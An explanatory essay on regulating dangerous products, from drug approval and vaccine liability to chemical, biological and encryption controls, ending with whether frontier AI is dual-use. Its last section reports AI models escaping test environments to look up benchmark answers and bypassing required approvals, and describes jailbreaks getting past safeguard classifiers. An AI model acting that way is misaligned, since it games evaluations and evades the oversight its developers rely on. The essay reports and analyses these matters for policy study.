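The 1962 law requires evidence that a drug works "for the marketed indication", as the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* puts it. An indication is the condition the drug treats. Approval therefore covers a particular product for a stated use, with a label that gives the dose and warnings. A company needs new evidence to market the same tablet for another disease.

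Thalidomide shows why the combination matters. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for a cancer of the bone marrow. The drug was as hazardous to a foetus as ever, but the risk was lower because women who might become pregnant could get it only if they used contraception and took regular pregnancy tests.

Approval also limits a weakness of the perfect-use test, which is that a company can describe its product's purpose to suit itself. A drug company proposes the intended use, but the FDA must approve it. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other conditions (off-label use), but the company generally may not promote it for them. Since 1951 federal law has also required a prescription for drugs that patients cannot use safely without supervision, so a doctor decides whether the approved product suits a particular patient.

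### Sorting drugs by abuse and medical use

Some medicines also attract people who aren't ill. The Controlled Substances Act, part of the Comprehensive Drug Abuse Prevention and Control Act of 1970, sorts such drugs into five lists, called schedules. The table summarises the findings that Title 21 of the U.S. Code requires for each schedule.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Dependence if abused | Example |
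|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None, and not accepted as safe even under supervision | No finding required | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes, sometimes with severe restrictions | May be severe | Fentanyl |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical, or high psychological | Ketamine |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III | Diazepam (Valium) |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV | Cough medicine with a little codeine |

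Only scientists in approved studies may handle Schedule I drugs. Patients can get drugs in the other schedules, generally on prescription, and everyone in the supply chain except the patient must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

The controlled substance schedules come closer than most laws to officially classifying dangerous products, but they classify by misuse and benefit, not by whether the harm is intrinsic. Tobacco is highly addictive and has no accepted medical use, which would seem to make it a candidate for Schedule I. But Congress excluded tobacco and alcohol from the definition of a controlled substance, so officials never have to decide whether to schedule them.

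Critics also call Schedule I circular. A drug stays there because it has no accepted medical use, and the restrictions make it harder to run the trials that could establish one. Congress partly accepted this criticism in 2025, when it simplified registration for researchers.

A drug's schedule can also depend on who sells it. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved marijuana products to Schedule III if they had FDA approval or came from a business with a state medical licence. A proposal to reschedule marijuana more widely was still before a DEA judge in November (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

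### One molecule under several rules

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that anaesthetists use during surgery and some cancer patients take through skin patches. It is also the main cause of American overdose deaths, mostly because criminal networks make and sell it. Executive Order 14367, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), calls illicit fentanyl "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and puts a lethal dose at two milligrams.

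Under the order, fentanyl is illicit if someone makes, distributes or dispenses it in violation of the Controlled Substances Act, or possesses it intending to do so. Because this definition does not depend on chemistry, the same molecule is a Schedule II medicine in a hospital pharmacy and officially a weapon of mass destruction in a trafficker's car. Read literally, the definition might also cover a patch that a patient sells to a neighbour.

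Fentanyl's chemical relatives face a harsher rule. Traffickers can alter the fentanyl molecule slightly to make a drug that is not yet on any schedule, so in July 2025 Congress permanently placed a whole class of these relatives in Schedule I. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the class includes thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. Some may be inactive, and some dangerous opioids fall outside the definition. As with new medicines, anyone who wants to use one of these chemicals must now produce the evidence first.

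### Trading liability for regulation

Approval does not usually protect a drug company from lawsuits. In 2009 the Supreme Court upheld an award to Diana Levine, a musician who lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Congress has limited lawsuits over childhood vaccines, because their makers were leaving the market.

In the 1970s and 1980s, parents blamed the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) vaccine for seizures and brain damage. Later research cast doubt on many of these claims. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) recounts that families filed nine product-liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the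 vaccine. Production problems at Lederle in 1984 caused shortages.

In 1986 Congress set up a compensation fund for vaccine injuries and paid for it with a tax on each dose. An injured person applies to a federal court, which uses an official table of injuries and the time within which each should appear. If the injury matches the table, the government must pay unless it proves that something else caused it. The applicant does not have to show that the vaccine was defective. An applicant unhappy with the result can still sue the manufacturer, but not over side effects that were "unavoidable" in a vaccine that was properly prepared and came with proper warnings.

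The dispute in *Bruesewitz* was over the word "unavoidable." Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old in 1992 when she began having seizures within a day of a DTP dose. The compensation court rejected her claim, and her parents sued, arguing that Lederle should have used a safer design. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a 6–2 majority, ruled against them. He reasoned that a different design could always avoid a side effect, so "unavoidable" only makes sense if courts take the existing design as given. He also rejected the argument that Congress had borrowed the word from comment k.

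In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that a side effect is unavoidable only if no feasible design would remove it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. This is close to the alternative-design test for ordinary products. She warned that otherwise nobody would make manufacturers keep up with scientific progress. Scalia answered that the 1986 law gives federal agencies the job of improving vaccines, and that manufacturers would have had little reason to return to the market if the law taxed them and still left them open to design claims.

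The exchange is easiest to justify when the product protects many people besides its buyer and losing one supplier can cause a shortage. It also means that if the agencies neglect vaccine design, no jury can correct them.

### How opioid makers came to be treated like tobacco companies

In 1996 Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone. According to its original FDA-approved label, slow absorption was believed to reduce abuse. But people could crush the tablets and get the whole dose at once. In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin, because its staff had promoted it as less addictive than other painkillers. The same offence had allowed inspectors to seize the elixir.

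Purdue pleaded guilty again in 2020. Mulvihill (2026), in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*, reports that the company admitted paying doctors through a speakers programme to prescribe its opioids. The company had also falsely told the DEA that it had an effective programme to keep its drugs off the black market.

States, towns and Native American tribes filed thousands of lawsuits against Purdue and other companies. As in the tobacco cases, they tried to recover public costs and focused on the companies' conduct. Many argued that aggressive marketing had created a public nuisance. Not every court agreed. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, but most of the large companies still settled.

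Purdue's $7.4 billion settlement took effect on 1 May 2026. It permanently bars the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, from selling opioids in the United States, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026). Purdue's successor, Knoa Pharma, still makes opioids but may not market them. Pattani (2026), in *Dubious Buys Raise Alarm Over Local Control of Opioid Cash*, expects all the opioid settlements to total about $60 billion over nearly two decades. That is a little over $3 billion a year, compared with about $8.2 billion a year under the tobacco settlement.

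Retailers are still settling opioid cases. In October 2026, CVS agreed to pay $315 million to end a federal case over its opioid prescriptions (PBS News, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026). The supermarket chain Albertsons reached a $773 million agreement with a group of states that month, though it was not yet final (Davidson, *Texas part of $773M opioid settlement with Albertsons*, 2026).

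The federal judge who sentenced Purdue in April 2026 also blamed the government for approving OxyContin and missing signs of abuse. She said she had sent drug dealers to prison for selling the same tablets, while nobody who started the epidemic would serve a sentence.

### Delay, cost and company data

Critics have long objected that patients die while they wait for a drug to be approved. If a drug would save 4,000 lives a year, delaying it for another year of trials leads to 4,000 deaths. Requiring the extra year might still be worthwhile if it also stops a drug that would have killed 6,000 people. Officials may give more weight to the deaths a bad drug causes, because newspapers can photograph its victims, while nobody can identify the people a delayed drug would have saved.

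In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Defenders reply that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. When the FDA had older medicines reviewed against the new standard, it found nearly a third of about 3,400 products ineffective. The agency has also become faster. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that fund more reviewers, and drugs for serious diseases can win approval on early evidence, with further trials to follow. Early approval reduces the delay but lets through some drugs that later prove ineffective.

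Estimates of the cost of developing a drug, including the cost of failed candidates, range from about $1 billion to well over $2 billion. These costs favour large companies and discourage work on rare diseases. Governments partly compensate with patents and periods of exclusive sale. Much of the money pays for knowledge that doctors would need anyway. No single patient or doctor could find out, for example, whether a drug causes one extra heart attack in every hundred users.

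Reliance on company data is harder to defend. The company that hopes to sell the drug usually designs, pays for and reports the trials. Regulators approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Critics said the company had played down earlier signs of these risks, which Merck denied.

The FDA can check the results companies submit. Its statisticians can reanalyse the data from individual patients, its inspectors visit trial sites, and since 2007 companies have had to register most trials publicly, which makes it harder to hide failed ones. Reviewers can also use evidence from other sources. In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide, and she pressed Merrell to explain it. Publicly run trials would remove the conflict of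 interest, but taxpayers would have to pay for trials of the nine drugs in ten that fail.

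## Biotechnology and cryptography: controlling dual-use knowledge

Testing products before sale, as regulators do with drugs, works poorly for a tank of chlorine, a virus sample or an encryption program, because most of the danger depends on what the buyer intends to do with it. Governments have therefore relied on four other methods, usually in combination, to control dual-use goods and knowledge.

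| Method | What officials check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of dangerous items | Whether the item is on the list | US Munitions List | New items escape until someone adds them |
| Ban on purposes | What the owner wants the item for | Chemical Weapons Convention | Intentions are hard to prove |
| Vetting of users | Who has access | US select-agent rules | A trusted person can still do harm |
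| Oversight of experiments | What a project is likely to produce | US policy on enhanced pathogens | Scientists cannot always predict results |

### Chemicals and the general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now binds 193 countries. Under its **general purpose criterion**, any toxic chemical, or precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty allows. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by OPCW, the body that enforces the treaty, explains that a chemical can fall under the ban without appearing on any of the treaty's lists. Article II allows peaceful work such as farming, industry and medicine, as well as protection against chemical attack, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

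Chlorine shows why the treaty's drafters chose this approach. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with it, and the German army killed soldiers with it at Ypres in 1915. None of the treaty's lists include it. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm people. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma, Syria, in 2018, killing 43 people. The status of tear gas also depends on its use, since police may fire it at rioters but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

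Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the treaty also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit its stated purpose. Fifty tonnes of chlorine are easy to explain at a city waterworks, but even fifty cylinders would be hard to explain at a helicopter base with no water to treat.

A purpose test also covers chemicals the drafters had never heard of. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the treaty did not list, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. Member countries added Novichoks to the strictest list the following year, mainly so inspectors could monitor them.

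The treaty's three lists, called schedules, determine how closely governments and inspectors watch each chemical. The table combines the treaty's reporting thresholds with ratings of commercial use from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Obligations* (2006), a guide for American companies.

| Schedule | Example | Commercial use | Yearly amount that a plant must declare |
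|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Low or none | Over 100 grams |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Low to moderate | Over 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | High | Over 30 tonnes |

The schedules take into account a chemical's legitimate uses as well as how deadly it is. Phosgene probably killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, yet it is in Schedule 3 because industry needs so much of it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*, countries may keep Schedule 1 chemicals only in small amounts for research, medical, pharmaceutical or defensive use. American drug schedules also consider benefit, and they restrict fentanyl less tightly than heroin because fentanyl has an accepted medical use.

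### From Asilomar to pathogen research policy

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it bans by purpose, but it has no inspectors, and a test based on quantity would work badly because organisms multiply. Governments have relied more on vetting users and overseeing experiments.

Oversight of recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, began with scientists themselves. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments because they worried that a harmless laboratory bacterium might acquire dangerous genes and escape. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and not to do a few experiments. They concentrated on accidents and mostly avoided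 discussing biological weapons.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Institutions that took its money had to set up biosafety committees, and private companies generally followed the guidelines voluntarily. NIH began relaxing them within three years, as no sign of the feared harms appeared. Local politicians also intervened, although Asilomar is often cited as a success for self-regulation. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and it later passed the first American law on the subject.

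Vetting came later, after people had misused pathogens or tried to get them dishonestly. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, obtained plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he ordered them. Congress then regulated transfers of the most dangerous organisms and toxins, known as **select agents**. It extended the rules to possession after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people. Laboratories must now register before holding any of the roughly sixty listed agents, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access to them.

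The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a government expert with authorised access, and a background check might well have cleared him.

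Lists and background checks don't cover the risk that a trusted scientist will create something worse than anything listed. In 2011 two research teams, one Dutch and one American, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed its mind. The Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He got one under protest, and both papers appeared in 2012.

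The United States stopped funding some research of this kind from 2014 to 2017. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, due to take effect a year later. It covered federally funded work in two categories:

- Category 1 was research on listed agents that could reasonably be expected to produce certain dangerous results, such as making a disease resistant to treatment.
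- Category 2 was research expected to create or enhance a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It needed review at a higher level of government.

In both categories, scientists had to identify the risk when they proposed the project, and the funding agency had to approve a plan for managing it before work could start.

President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. His executive order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The order also suspended such research in the United States until officials wrote a stricter policy, and it allowed the government to cut off violators' funding for up to five years. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis. Officials missed their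 September deadline for the new policy, leaving scientists without a settled definition of which research was paused.

### Screening DNA orders

Researchers can now order DNA from companies that make it to specification, so guarding laboratory stocks is no longer enough. In **synthesis screening**, the company compares each order with a list of genetic sequences from dangerous organisms. If an order is suspicious, the company vets the customer and checks whether they have a legitimate reason for it.

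Many of the largest suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. Screening costs money because experts have to examine the matches, most of which come from ordinary researchers. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, 1 per cent of them produce a match, and each match takes an expert an hour to examine. The company pays for 1,000 hours of work a year, so a competitor that does not screen can charge less.

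An American framework issued in 2024 was meant to reduce that advantage by requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. The May 2025 order gave officials ninety days to revise the framework, and they missed that deadline too. At the start of 2026, the United States had no general law requiring suppliers to screen, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill early that year to create one. British guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

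Better software is also necessary. In 2025 Microsoft scientists and their colleagues reported that some screening programs missed toxins that had been redesigned with AI. They had warned suppliers first so that the programs could be improved, but the improved programs still missed some. Researchers who want the study's sensitive data must apply to a biosecurity organisation, which checks who they are and why they need it.

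### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s, the American government treated most strong encryption as military equipment. It was on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it.

Officials usually allowed exports of mass-market software only if its encryption keys were short. A 40-bit key is a string of forty ones and zeros, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, used about 120 computers to find one in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computers 65,536 times as long, or about 1,400 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in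 56 hours.

Export limits did little to stop criminals inside the United States from using encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the **Clipper chip**, which would encrypt telephone calls while allowing police to listen with legal authorisation. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, designed the chip. Two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key, and police would need both halves to decrypt a call.

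The chip was meant to separate encryption's benefits from its harms. Critics objected that the stored keys would attract spies and that foreigners would not buy telephones the American government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the feature that gave police access. The telephones had few buyers besides the government, and the project had ended by 1996.

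### Bernstein v. United States and the retreat from control

The export rules also restricted publication. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued, arguing that the rule violated his freedom of speech.

The government's position was awkward because officials treated printed and electronic code differently. In 1994 they had let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing code printed in the book. A program's **source code**, the version that programmers write, can instruct a computer, but people can also read and learn from it.

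A federal judge ruled for Bernstein, and in 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. It found that the licensing system was a prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking) and gave officials too much discretion. The court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on whether the licensing system was constitutional. But in 2000 another appeals court had held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

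The government had relaxed its export controls on encryption in two main steps. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop systems that would let police recover keys. In January 2000 the department allowed companies to sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and lifted most restrictions on source code that was already public.

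Commercial pressure probably mattered more to that second step than Bernstein's case did. The appeals court had ruled only on source code, but the new rules also freed finished products. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and foreign companies could supply it. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. American export limits therefore cost American companies sales without keeping encryption away from foreign criminals.

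Exporters must still submit certain products for review, and they cannot freely sell to countries under embargo. Governments also still seek access to encrypted data. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into its most secure online backups, and Apple stopped offering them to British customers.

### Why biology kept tighter controls

Biology's strictest controls apply to materials and experiments, which governments can restrict without censoring anyone. An inspector can find unregistered pathogens in a freezer, and NIH can withhold a grant. Attempts to keep scientists from publishing have fared about as badly in biology as in cryptography, as happened with the bird flu papers. Anyone can easily copy an encryption program, so controlling it is much more like controlling a publication than controlling a pathogen.

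The rules also affected very different numbers of people. Only a few hundred American organisations hold select agents, and many depend on public money. By 2000, millions of people were using encryption whenever they shopped online, and large companies were lobbying for weaker rules. DNA synthesis fits this explanation too, because it is a private, international business with many ordinary customers, and governments have mostly left screening to the companies.

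Biotechnology and cryptography also differ in their worst outcomes. An engineered virus could kill millions of people before a vaccine was ready, since even the first COVID-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took most of a year. The dead could include the scientists who made the virus and their families, which gives biologists a personal reason to accept precautions. Encryption can help criminals hide terrible crimes, but police have other ways to investigate them, and the same encryption prevents fraud and spying, so weakening it for everyone could easily do more harm than good.

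### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

The 1990s rules restricted encryption, which mostly protects its users. In 2026 the debate shifted to cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption. Cryptanalysis is more like experiments on dangerous viruses, because a new method of attack helps engineers replace weak systems but also helps thieves and spies until the engineers have replaced them.

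AI companies could publish such work freely when nobody depended on the systems it weakened. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other worked only on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because engineers were still choosing new standards.

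Later discoveries affected encryption already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer **post-quantum** standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers.

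*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate switch to post-quantum cryptography in national security systems. Cloudflare's chief executive advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Both methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments.

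Accounts differ on whether the NSA also asked the companies to stop their research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the agency's request. VandeHei also reports a request, but found it unclear whether every company complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

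Reuters' sources also described rules the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. It was unclear whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports withholding dangerous details while engineers prepare a defence, but opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust an encryption system because experts have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser also argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument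 does not depend on the company's success.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in their statement. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees the results. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed to attack.

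The foreign-supply argument is less certain than it was in 1999, when Hoffman's team could count products already on sale. Nobody has shown publicly that a foreign laboratory has found the same weaknesses, but two American companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only ninety days behind. On those figures, the pause would have used up almost two-thirds of the American lead, although the lead in breaking codes may differ from the lead in general ability.

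Security clearances would also work less well here than background checks do for pathogens. A laboratory can keep someone who fails a check away from its samples, but a cryptographer who loses access to a proof still remembers it. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign, and one source told Reuters that some might be barred from seeing their own work.

Temporary secrecy about the methods is easier to defend, because officials fear that China could steal them and because a replacement for the weak encryption already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems to the replacement in the first half of 2027, but organisations with older equipment may take much longer. Switching also cannot protect messages that a spy agency has already intercepted and stored, so the methods could remain useful to attackers for years.

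## The case that frontier AI is dual-use

The companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses describe their models much as governments describe pathogens and codes. Anthropic calls AI "fundamentally a dual-use technology". The label suits AI developers, since regulators tend to treat a dual-use industry as a partner, but it may still be correct. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

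1. The main harms from frontier AI come from misuse or careless deployment.
2. The same capability serves good and bad ends.
3. Safeguards can prevent much of the harm and keep most of the benefit.
4. Governments should therefore treat frontier AI as they treat biotechnology or encryption.

### Misuse and careless deployment

Developers discuss misuse prominently when they release a model. When Anthropic announced its most capable public model so far in June 2026, it warned that without safeguards people could use the model's hacking abilities to cause serious damage (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September version, the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but it could not replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one.

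In "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a case of careless deployment. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals an AI tool, much simpler than frontier models, that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of the cases it predicted in testing were ones that doctors had already found.

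One objection to calling AI dual-use is that it can do harm that no user wanted. Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. In September, after incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by a model acting against its developers' intentions from "very low" to "low". Defenders of the dual-use view reply that these are defects, which engineers can reduce. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives them some support, since the new model was much less likely than the previous one to reach outside its test environment when given an impossible task. But it still sometimes bypassed approvals it was supposed to wait for. People who think AI is harmful by nature doubt that better training will ever remove such behaviour completely.

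The premise also leaves out harm from AI that works well and does what its maker intended. Narayanan and Kapoor mention substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, and they expect inequality to be one of AI's harms. A publisher that replaces a translator with a chatbot is not misusing the chatbot, so under the perfect-use test the translator's loss is intrinsic harm. Governments have usually responded to such losses with benefits and retraining, and have seldom restricted the machines. That is a reasonable policy, but it means the premise is only about attacks and accidents.

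Developers also write the usage policies that define misuse. Unlike a drug's intended use, these policies don't need official approval in the United States.

### One capability with two uses

The second premise is easiest to defend in biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. A malicious user can exploit this overlap by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research.

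In computing, the overlap is nearly as large. Anthropic lets users of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code but blocks them from developing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. This restriction also affects penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report what they find.

Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but inspectors can more easily tell its civilian uses from its military ones. As Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb*, a country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Under nuclear energy agreements with the United States, nearly fifty countries can receive fuel but agree to avoid the processes most useful for weapons. AI has no comparable dividing line. The same system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and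 both might ask it similar questions.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for civilian use, and enriching uranium for a power station takes well over half the work of enriching it for a bomb. Inspectors can still measure how enriched uranium is, but nobody has a comparable measurement for an AI model, because its dangerous uses depend on the same general skills as its useful ones. The two technologies are more alike at the production stage, because training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track much as they track centrifuges.

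The good and bad uses of a shared capability do not necessarily balance. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one way into a network that the defender must protect in full, but a software company that finds a flaw first can send the fix to millions of machines. The attacker's advantage could be larger in biology, because a new treatment needs years of trials. Calling AI as a whole "dual-use" hides these differences between fields.

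The second premise also makes the third harder to defend. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker need exactly the same skill, a developer cannot remove it for only one of them. The developer can instead restrict who uses the skill or try to judge each request by its apparent purpose, and Anthropic does both.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

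Fable's main safeguard is a set of **classifiers**, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier detects a risky request, it sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through.

This arrangement let Anthropic release the model much sooner. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient and limited access to a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public. At launch, its safeguards interrupted fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

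The safeguards seem to make the model only modestly worse at programming. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. The safeguards lowered the model's score by about 8 per cent, although each figure has a standard error of about two points, so chance may explain part of the gap. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that none of the 66 tasks concerns hacking. They include physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster, so the classifiers were interrupting harmless work. Anthropic attributes the gap to an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity safeguards.

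Biologists lost much more, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. An update in August cut biology interruptions by about 85 per cent, mostly for everyday medical and educational questions. But the classifiers still blocked questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. Whether safeguards keep "most of the benefit" therefore depends on the user. Biologists can apply for Mythos, but in September it was available only to a limited set of American organisations.

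These figures measure the safeguards' drawbacks. The harm they prevent is harder to measure, because an attacker who gives up leaves little trace. Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and found no evidence of a critical failure. But the model still has the dangerous abilities, and the company concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to **jailbreaks**, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

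Within days of the June launch, Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws. Anthropic then tested several weaker models and found they could identify the same flaws. That makes the bypass less alarming, but it also suggests that some of what the safeguards block is easy to get elsewhere.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

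Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to try to make it less dangerous. It did this because its Kimi models are **open-weight**, meaning anyone can download the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A classifier on Moonshot's own servers cannot check what people do with a downloaded copy.

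Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

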